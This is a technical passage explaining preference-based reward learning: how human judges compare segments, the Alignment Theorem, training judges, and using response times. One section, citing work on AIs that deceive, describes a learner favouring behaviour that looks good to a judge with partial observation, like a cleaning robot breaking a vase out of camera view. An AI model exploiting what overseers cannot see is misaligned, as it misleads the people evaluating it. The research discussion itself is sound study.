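| What the judge believes | Segment | Partial return | Steps still to go | Expected afterwards | Bootstrapped return | Chance of being chosen |
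|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | A | −1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12% |
| Dead end | B | −2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| Wraps around | A | −1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 98% |
| Wraps around | B | −2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2% |

The two judges want the same thing but give opposite answers. Cumulative advantage produces the same percentages if we calculate it from each judge's own beliefs, because both segments start on square 2.

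### Interpreting the answers

Suppose the left edge is a dead end and the learner has this information, but the judge thinks the grid wraps around. What the learner infers depends on which account it assumes.

With cumulative advantage, the learner assumes the judge knows the grid too. The judge seems to want the robot at a dead end, so the learner infers a large reward at the left edge. The robot then goes there and keeps pushing against the wall.

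A learner that assumes partial return can explain the judge's expectations only as reward, so it also assigns too much reward to the step to the left. This happens even when the judge's beliefs are correct. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward models in Christiano and colleagues' experiments assigned reward to events that only signalled later reward. In chess, a judge who only wants to win will often prefer clips in which the opponent loses their queen, and the learner may then treat capturing queens as a goal in itself.

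With bootstrapped return, the learner fits two functions, $r$ and $V$. $V$ captures the judge's high opinion of square 1, while $r$ still gives −1 for each step and 10 for the treasure. The learner then plans without $V$, using only $r$ and its own accurate map, so the robot turns right.

We can separate $V$ from $r$ using the data because $V$ depends only on where a segment ends, while $r$ depends on every step. Suppose one segment takes the step to square 1, and another takes the same step and then bumps into the wall. Both end on square 1, so $V$ cancels, whatever the judge believes about that square. If the judge prefers the shorter segment 73% of the time, the wasted step must have a reward of $-1$.

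### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works for a wide class of judges. Their Alignment Theorem connects preferences between segments, which we can ask about, with preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery here is a probability distribution over endless trajectories. A learner needs to know which lotteries the person prefers, because choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery. The theorem rests on two axioms:

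- **Reward representation.** Some reward function ranks lotteries as the person does, by their expected total reward. Endless totals can be infinite, so the formal version discounts later rewards and then lets the discounting shrink to nothing.
- **Alignment.** The judge imagines some policy and some way for the environment to respond. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the lottery that begins with that segment and continues as they imagine.

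The imagined future can be wrong, and the imagined policy can be poor. But in that future, how often each state occurs in the long run must not depend on where the segment ended.

Under these axioms, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces the judge's preferences between segments. In every such pair, $r$ also ranks lotteries as the person does. A learner that matches all the judge's preferences between segments has therefore found a reward function it can safely plan with.

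To see why such a pair exists, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the judge's imagined future. Because of the condition, $\bar r$ is the same for every segment. We subtract it from every reward, and let $V(s)$ be the expected sum of what remains from state $s$ onwards. The judge's score for a segment is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\big) + V(s_T)$$

The judge's beliefs affect $V$ and $\bar r$, but they change the reward function only by a constant. Subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of endless trajectories. It can change the ranking in a task that ends and gives no reward afterwards, because a bonus for every step encourages a robot to delay finishing.

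A judge who follows partial return has $V = 0$ everywhere, which can violate the alignment axiom. If one state gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1, this judge prefers collecting the 1 and ending up in the bad state to simply being in the good state. No future confined to these two states justifies that preference. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding a fictitious state with no reward. The judge imagines that every segment leads to this state, and so in effect assumes that no reward follows the segment.

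The theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from planning, because it also relies on a normative assumption. This is the alignment axiom, which excludes a judge who always picks the segment they expect to turn out worse. Comparisons also contain information that actions lack, since a judge watching a clip reacts to what happened, while a driver's choice of road reveals only what the driver hoped for.

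### How many comparisons this takes

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated judges on a five-by-five grid. Both judges gave the top right square a reward of 1 and every other square 0. One believed the walls were solid and the other believed the grid wrapped around, so they disagreed about the value of the other corners. They compared random segments of length 3, with logistic noise in their answers. The learner fitted a separate reward and a separate value for each square.

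The learner recovered the same reward function from both judges. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the root mean squared error down to 0.1. A person who took four seconds per comparison would need almost 17 hours to make that many, and the map had only 25 squares. A reward function with fewer parameters should need fewer comparisons, but the experiment didn't test this.

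Learning became much slower when the experimenters multiplied the judge's values by 2, 4 or 8. When two segments lead to equally good positions, an extra reward of 1 in one segment raises the probability that the judge chooses it from 50% to 73%. If that segment already leads by 5 because it ends in a better position, the same reward raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, which is very hard to detect.

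The 15,000 comparisons came from a deliberately difficult test that excluded pairs ending on the same square. Learning was faster when all segments ended on the same square, and the advantage was greatest when the judge's values were large. A designer who can choose the segments should therefore look for pairs that end in the same place. With those pairs, even an ordinary reward model based on partial return correctly interprets the choices of a judge who has false beliefs about the future.

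### When the learner assumes the wrong account

The learner may not know which account describes the judge. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether each combination leads to the right reward function, given unlimited data and a learner that knows how the environment works:

| How the judge scores segments | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
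|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because, unlike cumulative advantage, it includes partial return as the special case $V = 0$. Suppose a robot in a good state gets a reward of $-0.1$ for staying and $0$ for leaving, but leaving takes it to a bad state where every step gives $-1$. A judge who compares single steps by partial return prefers the clip in which the robot leaves. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage then infers that leaving is the better decision, so its robot moves to the bad state.

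Partial return fails when the judge thinks ahead, because what the learner infers depends on which pairs the judge sees. Suppose that, in the same state, one action earns a reward of 0 and another earns 0.5. If most segments with the first action end in states the judge values at 1, and most segments with the second end in states the judge values at −1, the judge will usually prefer the first. The learner will then rank the two actions in the wrong order, even if the judge's expectations are correct.

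The middle row shows the limit of the approach. A judge who follows cumulative advantage rates each action by what they expect it to lead to. If this judge believes the grid wraps around and sees the robot push against the left wall, they rate the move as excellent. A judge who follows bootstrapped return notices that the robot has not moved and has wasted a step. Both judges hold the same false belief, but the learner can recover the true reward only from the second. The advantage of bootstrapped return therefore depends on judges taking account of what they actually see.

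### What people do

Knox and colleagues asked people to compare segments from a grid world. Regret predicted their answers better than partial return did. Reward functions fitted with the regret model also tended to produce better policies.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, gives figures for similar judgements from later experiments. People compared short drives by a delivery van. The reward was −1 for each move, or −2 on brick roads, +1 for a coin, +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these rules before judging, so the experimenters knew the true reward of every segment.

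Participants in the control groups received no instructions about how to compare the drives. On maps without chance events, they chose the segment with less regret 56% to 73% of the time, depending on the group, and the segment with the higher partial return 49% to 60% of the time. Some of this gap may come from ties, since many short drives have the same partial return.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but it doesn't show that they judge decisions rather than prospects. Both studies mostly used maps where nothing happens by chance, so regret and bootstrapped return with correct values were closely related. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a map with tunnels that led to random places. On that map, regret matched 66% of the control group's answers, while a score based on the reward in the segment and the change in expected future reward matched 68%,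 a difference too small to settle the question. Because everyone had learned the rules of the map, the experiments provide little evidence about judges with false beliefs.

Knox and colleagues also show in theory that unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, but comparisons based on partial return may not be. For example, if all the segments have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every move changes none of the judge's answers. But a van whose true reward is −1 per move would then get +1 per move, and it could collect more reward by driving around for ever than by making the delivery.

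The proof for regret requires exact values of $V^*$ and $Q^*$. It also assumes that judges recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when judges lack expertise.

### Contrastive preference learning

Calculating regret takes a lot of computation, because each change to the reward function also changes $V^*$ and $Q^*$. Contrastive preference learning avoids the calculation by fitting a policy directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that Hejna and colleagues (2023) derived the method from the regret account.

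The derivation uses a policy that follows the Boltzmann rule, with $V(s)$ as the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over all actions. The probability of an action is then $e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$, so its logarithm, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is the advantage of the action. We can therefore replace the cumulative advantage of a segment with the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, and the reward function disappears from the formula. In its simplest form, the loss for a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$ is

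$$L(\pi) = -\log \frac{\pi(\sigma^+)}{\pi(\sigma^+) + \pi(\sigma^-)}, \qquad \pi(\sigma) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the policy gives each of the two actions in the preferred segment a probability of 0.5, and gives the two in the rejected segment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.25 and 0.1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the preferred segment is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1), or 71%. Training makes the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. It uses supervised learning, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

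Like Direct Preference Optimization, this method has no separate reward model but still makes assumptions about the judge. It assumes that the judge compares the quality of decisions and knows which decisions are good. If the judge wrongly thinks the treasure grid wraps around, the policy learns to go left. A learner that had fitted $r$ and $V$ separately could plan again with a correct map, but this method has no separate reward to plan with. The same problem arises if the map changes after training.

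### Changing the judge to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to make judges behave more like the learner's model. They compared three ways of doing this:

- **Showing the score.** The screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside the clip. This requires the true reward, so it can only show whether people are open to influence.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the scores and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. They then judged 50 new pairs.
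- **Changing the question.** Instead of asking which path people preferred, the experimenters asked which had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

They also repeated the training with a different game for the final judgements, and repeated the question experiment on the map with random tunnels. On that map, one of the targets was the change in expected return, which is the bootstrapped return with correct values, minus the value of the starting state. The table gives the share of answers that match a judge who follows the target account without noise:

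| What the experimenters changed | Target account | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
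| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, map with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, map with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing the score and training both had large effects on the original map, especially for partial return, which people don't follow naturally. Training for regret made no difference in the new game. Participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them out.

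Changing the question takes the least effort of the methods, but only the partial return question clearly worked. The paper's summary lists the regret question as a slight, non-significant improvement in matching answers on the original map, but the detailed figures show a slight fall.

These results come from few judges, only nine or ten per group except when the score was on screen. The significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although each judge gave about 50. The experimenters also excluded many participants who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment. In the training experiment they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

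Judges who follow the model more closely don't always produce a better reward function. When the learner assumed partial return in the original game, answers from people trained on partial return led to near-optimal policies less often than answers from untrained people. The segments were mostly the same length, so the data provided little evidence about whether a constant should be added to every reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons between a drive that reached the destination early and one still on the road, and the policies improved. A designer who uses partial return should include such pairs from the start.

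Training people on partial return also means telling them to ignore something they care about. They rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while people trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. The experimenters had taught everyone a reward function, so the training could change only how people expressed it. People judging by their own wishes have no set score to calculate, and the same instructions might change what they say they want.

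One could instead ask both kinds of question and fit a separate model to each set of answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the lottery example again to explain why this could help. The learner can infer from partial return that winning is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

So far, the judge has been wrong or uncertain only about the future. A judge may also fail to see everything that happened during the segment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem. Marklund and Van Roy summarise the danger by saying that the learner may come to favour behaviour that looks good in what the judge can see but is actually bad.

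A natural way to model such a judge is to average over everything that might have happened. If the judge sees an observation $o$, such as the view from one camera, the score is

$$\sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma \mid o)\, R(\sigma)$$

where $P(\sigma \mid o)$ is the probability that the judge gives to the full segment $\sigma$ after seeing $o$.

Suppose a cleaning robot leaves some dust in one clip, for a total reward of 4. In another, it cleans the whole room but breaks a vase behind the sofa, where the camera can't see. A clean room is worth 6 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The judge sees a spotless room and thinks there is a 10% chance that something broke out of sight. The judge therefore expects a reward of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0, or 5.4, and chooses this clip 80% of the time. If the judge could see the broken vase, that would fall to 2%.

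A standard reward model treats these answers as evidence that breaking the vase is acceptable. Bootstrapped return doesn't help either, because it allows for false beliefs about the future but assumes that the judge sees the segment itself.

A learner that models the judge's belief can avoid this conclusion. If the judge thought the accident had a 10% chance and the learner models this, it can attribute the choice to the 90% chance of a clean room with nothing broken. But the choice still gives very little information about how bad a broken vase is. The learner needs comparisons in which the judge can see the damage, so adding a second camera may help more than collecting thousands of extra answers.

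Other work adds hidden variables to the model of the judge. Gong and Zhang (2020) study people who rate trajectories instead of comparing them. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the study shows that a learner may infer the wrong reward if it ignores raters' false beliefs about how the environment works. Kausik and colleagues (2024) assume that feedback depends on the judge's hidden internal state as well as on the visible situation. This state could be tiredness, for example, if a judge becomes harsher towards the end of a long session.

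### When the learner's estimates of beliefs are wrong

A learner that represents beliefs has to estimate them, and its estimates will contain errors. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how such errors reach the learned reward. In their setting, neither the judge nor the learner observes the true state directly. The learner works as follows:

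1. It fits a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations each state produces.
2. It uses this model and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state at every step of the recorded segments.
3. It replaces the reward at each step with the average reward over these probabilities.
4. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's answers, using the sums of these averages.

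An error in the first step therefore changes the beliefs, which change the segment scores, which change the fitted reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zolnouri and Cayci bound the final error by three terms:

$$\text{reward error} \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}} + \frac{T\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + \sqrt{\zeta}$$

The first term comes from the limited number of answers, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features in the reward function, and $\rho$ measures how informative the answers are in the worst case. The second comes from the average belief error $\varepsilon$ over segments of $T$ steps. The third comes from *regularisation*, a small adjustment $\zeta$ that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons give little information about some features.

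More comparisons directly reduce only the first term. In the analysis, $\zeta$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the other two terms together shrink with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. To halve them, the learner must cut its belief error to a quarter. After enough comparisons, it is therefore better to spend money on a more accurate model of the hidden state than on more answers.

The bound is less useful for estimating how many comparisons a project needs. If the total rewards of two segments can differ by at most 2, $\rho$ is about 0.1. If they can differ by 10, $\rho$ falls to about 0.00005, and the bound requires over five million times as many comparisons to keep the first term the same.

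The guarantee also requires the world to be fairly unpredictable, so that old errors in the beliefs fade. Zolnouri and Cayci measure this with

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the places the same action can lead to from two different states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. Both lie between 0 and 1. If $\kappa_P = 0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the expected belief error is at most twice the error the model adds at each step. The guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 1. When actions have almost certain results, $\kappa_P$ can be close to 0, and the condition fails. This excludes many simple gridworlds, although learning may still work in them.

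Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that the judge's answers follow the beliefs a correct model would produce, and that only the learner's estimates are wrong. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a judge who thinks the grid wraps around or who trusts a single camera too much. For these judges, the learner would have to estimate the false belief. An error in that estimate would probably distort the reward in a similar way, but the bound doesn't quantify the distortion.

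## Using response times to see how a choice was made

The methods so far learn only from what the judge chose. The time the judge took is also informative, because people usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Software can record this time without asking the judge for anything extra. To learn from it, the learner needs a model of how the judge reaches a decision.

### The drift-diffusion model

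In the drift-diffusion model, the judge starts with no evidence for either segment and gathers it over time. On average, the evidence changes at a steady rate, the *drift*, equal to the difference in reward, $\Delta = R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)$. Noise also pushes the evidence up and down. The judge chooses the first segment if the evidence reaches a threshold $a$, and the second if it reaches $-a$.

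Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version called the EZ-diffusion model. After time $\tau$ the evidence is $\Delta\tau$ plus noise with variance $\tau$. The probability of choosing the first segment and the mean decision time are then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\Delta}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

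The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. If the two segments are equally good, the mean time is $a^2$. $T$ includes only the time spent deciding, not the time spent reading or watching.

The formula for the choice doesn't involve time. It is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 2a$, and a threshold of $a = ½$ gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A learner that ignores response times therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model.

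The threshold represents the judge's caution. If the reward difference is 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the chance of choosing the better segment from 88% to 98% and the mean response time from 0.76 to 1.93. Doubling the reward difference while keeping the threshold at 1 also raises the chance to 98%, but reduces the mean time to 0.48. The learner can therefore use response times to tell a careful judge from one with a strong preference.

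### Why near-certain choices say little about strength

Suppose we want to estimate the reward difference for one pair of segments by asking about it many times. The *asymptotic variance* measures how uncertain the estimate is. Dividing it by the number of answers gives the approximate variance of the estimate. With a threshold of 1, Sawarni and colleagues' general formulas reduce to $1/(4p(1-p))$ for choices alone, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first segment, and to $1/\mathbb{E}[T]$ for choices with response times:

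| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better segment | Mean time | Variance from choices alone | Variance with response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 101 | 3.0 |

To estimate a reward difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 240 answers without response times and 130 with them. For a difference of 3, it needs about 10,000 without them and 300 with them.

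We can judge the strength of a preference from choices alone only by how often the agent picks the option it likes less. With a reward difference of 3, we would expect this two or three times in a thousand choices, and with a difference of 4, less than once. In either case, it most likely won't happen in a hundred choices, and the estimate that best fits a hundred identical choices is an infinite difference. The mean response times for the two differences are 0.33 and 0.25, which are much easier to tell apart.

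Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. Because the choices barely vary, the shop can learn little from them about which products a customer came close to buying, but a slow skip suggests that the customer was tempted.

A single response time is still weak evidence. For a reward difference of 3, the standard deviation of the response time is 0.19, more than half the mean. So the learner has to combine many answers, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

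### From times to rewards

If we record a choice $c$ as 1 for the first segment and −1 for the second, the evidence at the moment of choice is $ac$. On average it is also $\Delta$ times the mean time, because it grows at rate $\Delta$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{\Delta}{a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Consistent, fast choices therefore mean a large difference in reward. If the threshold is unknown but constant, the learner recovers each reward divided by the same number, so the order of the rewards doesn't change.

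Li and colleagues took the first step towards using this ratio in interactive preference learning. Their learner asks about the same pairs repeatedly, calculates the ratio for each pair, and uses linear regression to estimate the weight of each feature in the reward. To find the person's favourite option in a limited time, it works in rounds and drops the options with the lowest estimated rewards after each one.

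To test this, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers to new questions. The learner chose the wrong option less often when it used response times. They also tried having the choice-only learner ask mostly about pairs with close estimated values, where choices are more informative. This made it less accurate, because the close pairs aren't known in advance and people take longer to answer them.

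### The orthogonal loss

Most preference datasets have too few answers to each pair to calculate a mean response time, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate the mean time $\hat t$ for each pair with a model trained on all the pairs. With a threshold of 1, the learner could then fit the reward difference $r$ by minimising $(c - r\hat t)^2$. But any error in $\hat t$ would cause an error in the estimate of $r$. If $\hat t$ is 10% too high, a true difference of 3 comes out as 2.73.

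The *orthogonal loss* adds a correction:

$$L(r) = \sum \big(c - (T-\hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the recorded decision time, and $\tilde r$ is a rough estimate of the reward difference. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit $\tilde r$ to the choices alone, as in a Bradley–Terry model.
2. Estimate $\hat t$, either with a separate network or by putting $\tilde r$ into the formula for the mean time.
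3. Keep both estimates fixed and fit the final reward by minimising the orthogonal loss, preferably on data not used in the first two steps.

If $\Delta$ and $t$ are the true values, then with unlimited data the error that remains in the reward difference is

$$\frac{(\Delta - \tilde r)(t - \hat t)}{\hat t}$$

This is a product of two errors, so it is small when both rough estimates are fairly good and zero if either is exact. Suppose again that the true difference is 3 and $\hat t$ is 10% too high. Even if the rough estimate of the reward difference is 2, the final estimate is 2.91.

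Sawarni and colleagues tested the orthogonal loss on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of around 500,000 examples of images generated from text prompts. They treated the scores of an existing model, PickScore, as the true rewards and trained a neural network to recover them. Training with the orthogonal loss recovered the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone or with the uncorrected loss, and led to better choices between new images. They simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows that the method works when its model of the judge is correct.

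Better estimates of strength also help some decisions more than others. In another simulation, Sawarni and colleagues used random neural networks as the true reward and didn't tell the learner the threshold. Adding response times to choices reduced the squared error in the reward by 29% to 50%, depending on the threshold. The reward lost by choosing the worse of two new options fell by only 14% to 20%, and the uncorrected loss did almost as well on this measure. A learner choosing between two certain outcomes only needs to know which is better. Strength matters more when the learner has to weigh a probable small gain against an unlikely disaster.

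### A test on human response times

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use a simpler loss that doesn't require an estimate of the mean time:

$$L(r) = \sum \Big(\frac{T}{2}\,r^2 - c\,r\Big)$$

With many answers, its minimum is at the ratio of mean choice to mean time. For a single pair with a threshold of 1, it gives the same variances as the last column of the table above.

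Echenique, Fallah and Jordan applied the model with response times to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted 40 others. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, less often than when they trained on choices alone. They also estimated that people were more patient than the choices alone suggested. They consider these estimates more credible because the model predicts better. Better prediction is reasonable support, but Shah and colleagues showed with mazes that a model can predict behaviour well even when its estimate of the reward is wrong.

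### ResponseRank

A learner can also use response times without the drift-diffusion formulas. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, among similar answers, such as those from the same judge, a faster one means a stronger preference. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't matter if one judge is twice as fast as another.

The learner groups the comparisons, for example by judge, and sorts each group from the fastest answer to the slowest. It then fits the reward so that a faster answer tends to have a larger $s$, the predicted reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The probability of the observed order comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places one at a time. Each remaining comparison takes the next place with probability proportional to $e^s$. An artificial entry with $s = 0$ always comes last, which favours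 rewards that are higher for the chosen option in every comparison.

Suppose a judge answers one comparison quickly and another slowly. If the learner predicts differences of 2 and 1, the probability of the observed order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.49$$

If the model predicts a difference of 1 for the fast answer and 2 for the slow one, the probability is only 0.22. A Bradley–Terry model would score this prediction the same as one of 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one, because both predict that the judge prefers the chosen options and both contain the same two differences. When a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so a dataset can include answers with no recorded time.

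With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61% to 83% of the data. The simulated groups answered at different speeds, and a method that assumed one fixed relation between time and reward did worse than one that ignored the times.

Results on real response times were much less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses. Even after grouping the answers by worker and text length, they found that response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. They suspect the recorded times were too long because the workers also had to rate the responses on several criteria and justify their choices.

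ResponseRank worked better on MultiPref when it measured preference strength by how much four workers agreed about a pair. With this measure, it scored three percentage points higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley–Terry's final score there. The reduction comes from using agreement rather than response times, and it requires several people to judge each pair.

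### Judges who disagree

Response times can also help when the data come from many anonymous judges with different preferences. Suppose 70% of judges prefer option A by 1, and 30% prefer option B by 3. The average preference for A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. But with a threshold of 1, the judges choose A 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted with this threshold estimates that A is better by 0.24, and more answers only narrow the uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

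Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average preference even if each judge answers only once. They give every answer a weight $w(T)$ that depends on its response time, and average $c \times w(T)$ over all the answers. The exact weight is a ratio of two infinite series, but for fast answers it is close to $a/T - 1/a$. With a threshold of 1, the weights are:

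| Response time | Weight of the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Echenique and colleagues prove that, for a judge with any reward difference, the average of $c \times w(T)$ is exactly that difference. Averaging over a mixture of judges therefore gives the average difference. Recording the times isn't enough without these weights. In the example, unlimited data would give the following results:

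| Method | Estimated advantage of A |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | 0.24 |
| Mean choice divided by mean time | 0.37 |
| Weighted answers | −0.20 |

The ratio of means fails because the judges who prefer A take longer, so they have too much influence on the mean time.

The learner needs the threshold to work out the weights, and can estimate it from how often the judge answers very quickly. A judge with a high threshold almost never answers instantly, even when the preference is strong.

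In simulations, the error of the choice-only estimate stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the weighted estimate kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also pooled 13,793 choices by 98 people from the money experiment and removed the labels showing who made each one. They then compared the direction of the preferences estimated from the pooled data with the average of separate estimates for each person. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) was about 0.998 for the weighted method and 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. These correspond to angles of about 4 and 6.5 degrees, so the bias from choices alone was small in this case. The separate estimates also came from choices alone, so they aren't an independent measure of what people wanted.

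Echenique and colleagues aim for the average because they want to maximise total satisfaction. Someone who thinks each judge should have one vote would choose A in the example. If the model is right, the learner can use response times to infer how strongly people feel, but not to decide whether strong feelings should count for more.

### Different thresholds

Comparing preference strength between people requires them to be equally cautious. Suppose two judges both prefer a segment by 1, but one has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 2. The cautious judge takes 1.93 time units on average instead of 0.76. A learner that assumes a threshold of 1 for both and divides mean choice by mean time will estimate the cautious judge's preference as 0.5. If it uses choices alone, it will overestimate the preference as 2, because the cautious judge chooses more consistently.

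If each judge answers the same question many times, these errors can cancel. Li and colleagues tested a formula by Chiong and colleagues that multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root, which gives the right answer here, √(0.5 × 2) = 1. The formula was less reliable than the ratio in their simulations. But they were looking for one person's favourite option, which stays the same if the ratio shrinks all of that person's preferences equally.

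Anonymous judges who answer once don't provide enough data for this. Echenique and colleagues prove that if thresholds vary, their estimate of the common threshold approaches the lowest one in the group. A few hasty judges could therefore distort the weights for everyone. The researchers suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observable group, such as each type of task, but this doesn't help when thresholds differ within a group.

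The model also assumes a fixed amount of noise. Someone whose evidence is twice as noisy behaves exactly like someone with half the reward difference and half the threshold. Choices and response times don't let the learner tell these people apart, so it will give the noisier person's preferences less weight.

### Reading time and long texts

The recorded time includes the time a judge needs to take in the options. Christiano and colleagues' judges needed only a few seconds to compare two short clips, so they may have spent much of that time watching. If 0.1 time units of watching remain in every recorded time, the ratio gives an estimate of 0.88 for a reward difference of 1 and 2.3 for a difference of 3. Strong preferences are underestimated the most because they lead to faster choices, and a fixed delay is a larger share of a short time.

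A constant delay doesn't reverse the order of two reward differences calculated this way. This may be why Li and colleagues' learner still found the best option almost as often when it used total response times. A learner that needs accurate strengths has to remove the delay. Sawarni and colleagues claim that a small error in the assumed delay has only a second-order effect on their method. But the correction in their loss can't remove the delay's effect on the reward, because it compares each recorded time with an estimated mean that contains the same delay, so the delay cancels.

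Even a small constant delay makes Echenique and colleagues' original threshold estimate useless, because it relies on the fastest answers. They derive a second version that estimates the delay and threshold together. This version assumes the delay is the same for everyone. They leave random or varying delays to future work.

Language model responses are a harder case, since a judge may need seconds for one pair and minutes for another. If two long responses take one extra time unit to read, the ratio turns a reward difference of 1 into 0.43, and the learner will treat slow reading as a weak preference. Echenique and colleagues suggest adding a feature to the reward to account for this. The extra term can represent a judge who prefers shorter responses, but it pushes the evidence towards one option, so it can't represent text that slows the judge down whichever response they prefer.

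### Distraction and mistaken beliefs

If a judge stops to answer the phone, the long response time makes it appear that they have almost no preference. Li and colleagues list varying attention among crowdworkers as a limitation of their method, and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable answers. Accidental clicks are a bigger problem for the weighted method. An answer given after 0.05 time units has a weight of 19, as much as 19 answers given after half a time unit. Under the model, such fast answers are extremely rare, so even a few careless ones can dominate the average.

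People's errors don't always fit the simple model either. The model predicts that a judge takes equally long, on average, to choose the better option as the worse one, but Echenique, Fallah and Jordan note that wrong answers are often faster than right ones in difficult tasks. They extend their method to a version of the model where the evidence starts at a random point, which allows for these fast errors. They also cover *race models*, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach the threshold is chosen. These models can describe choices between more than two options.

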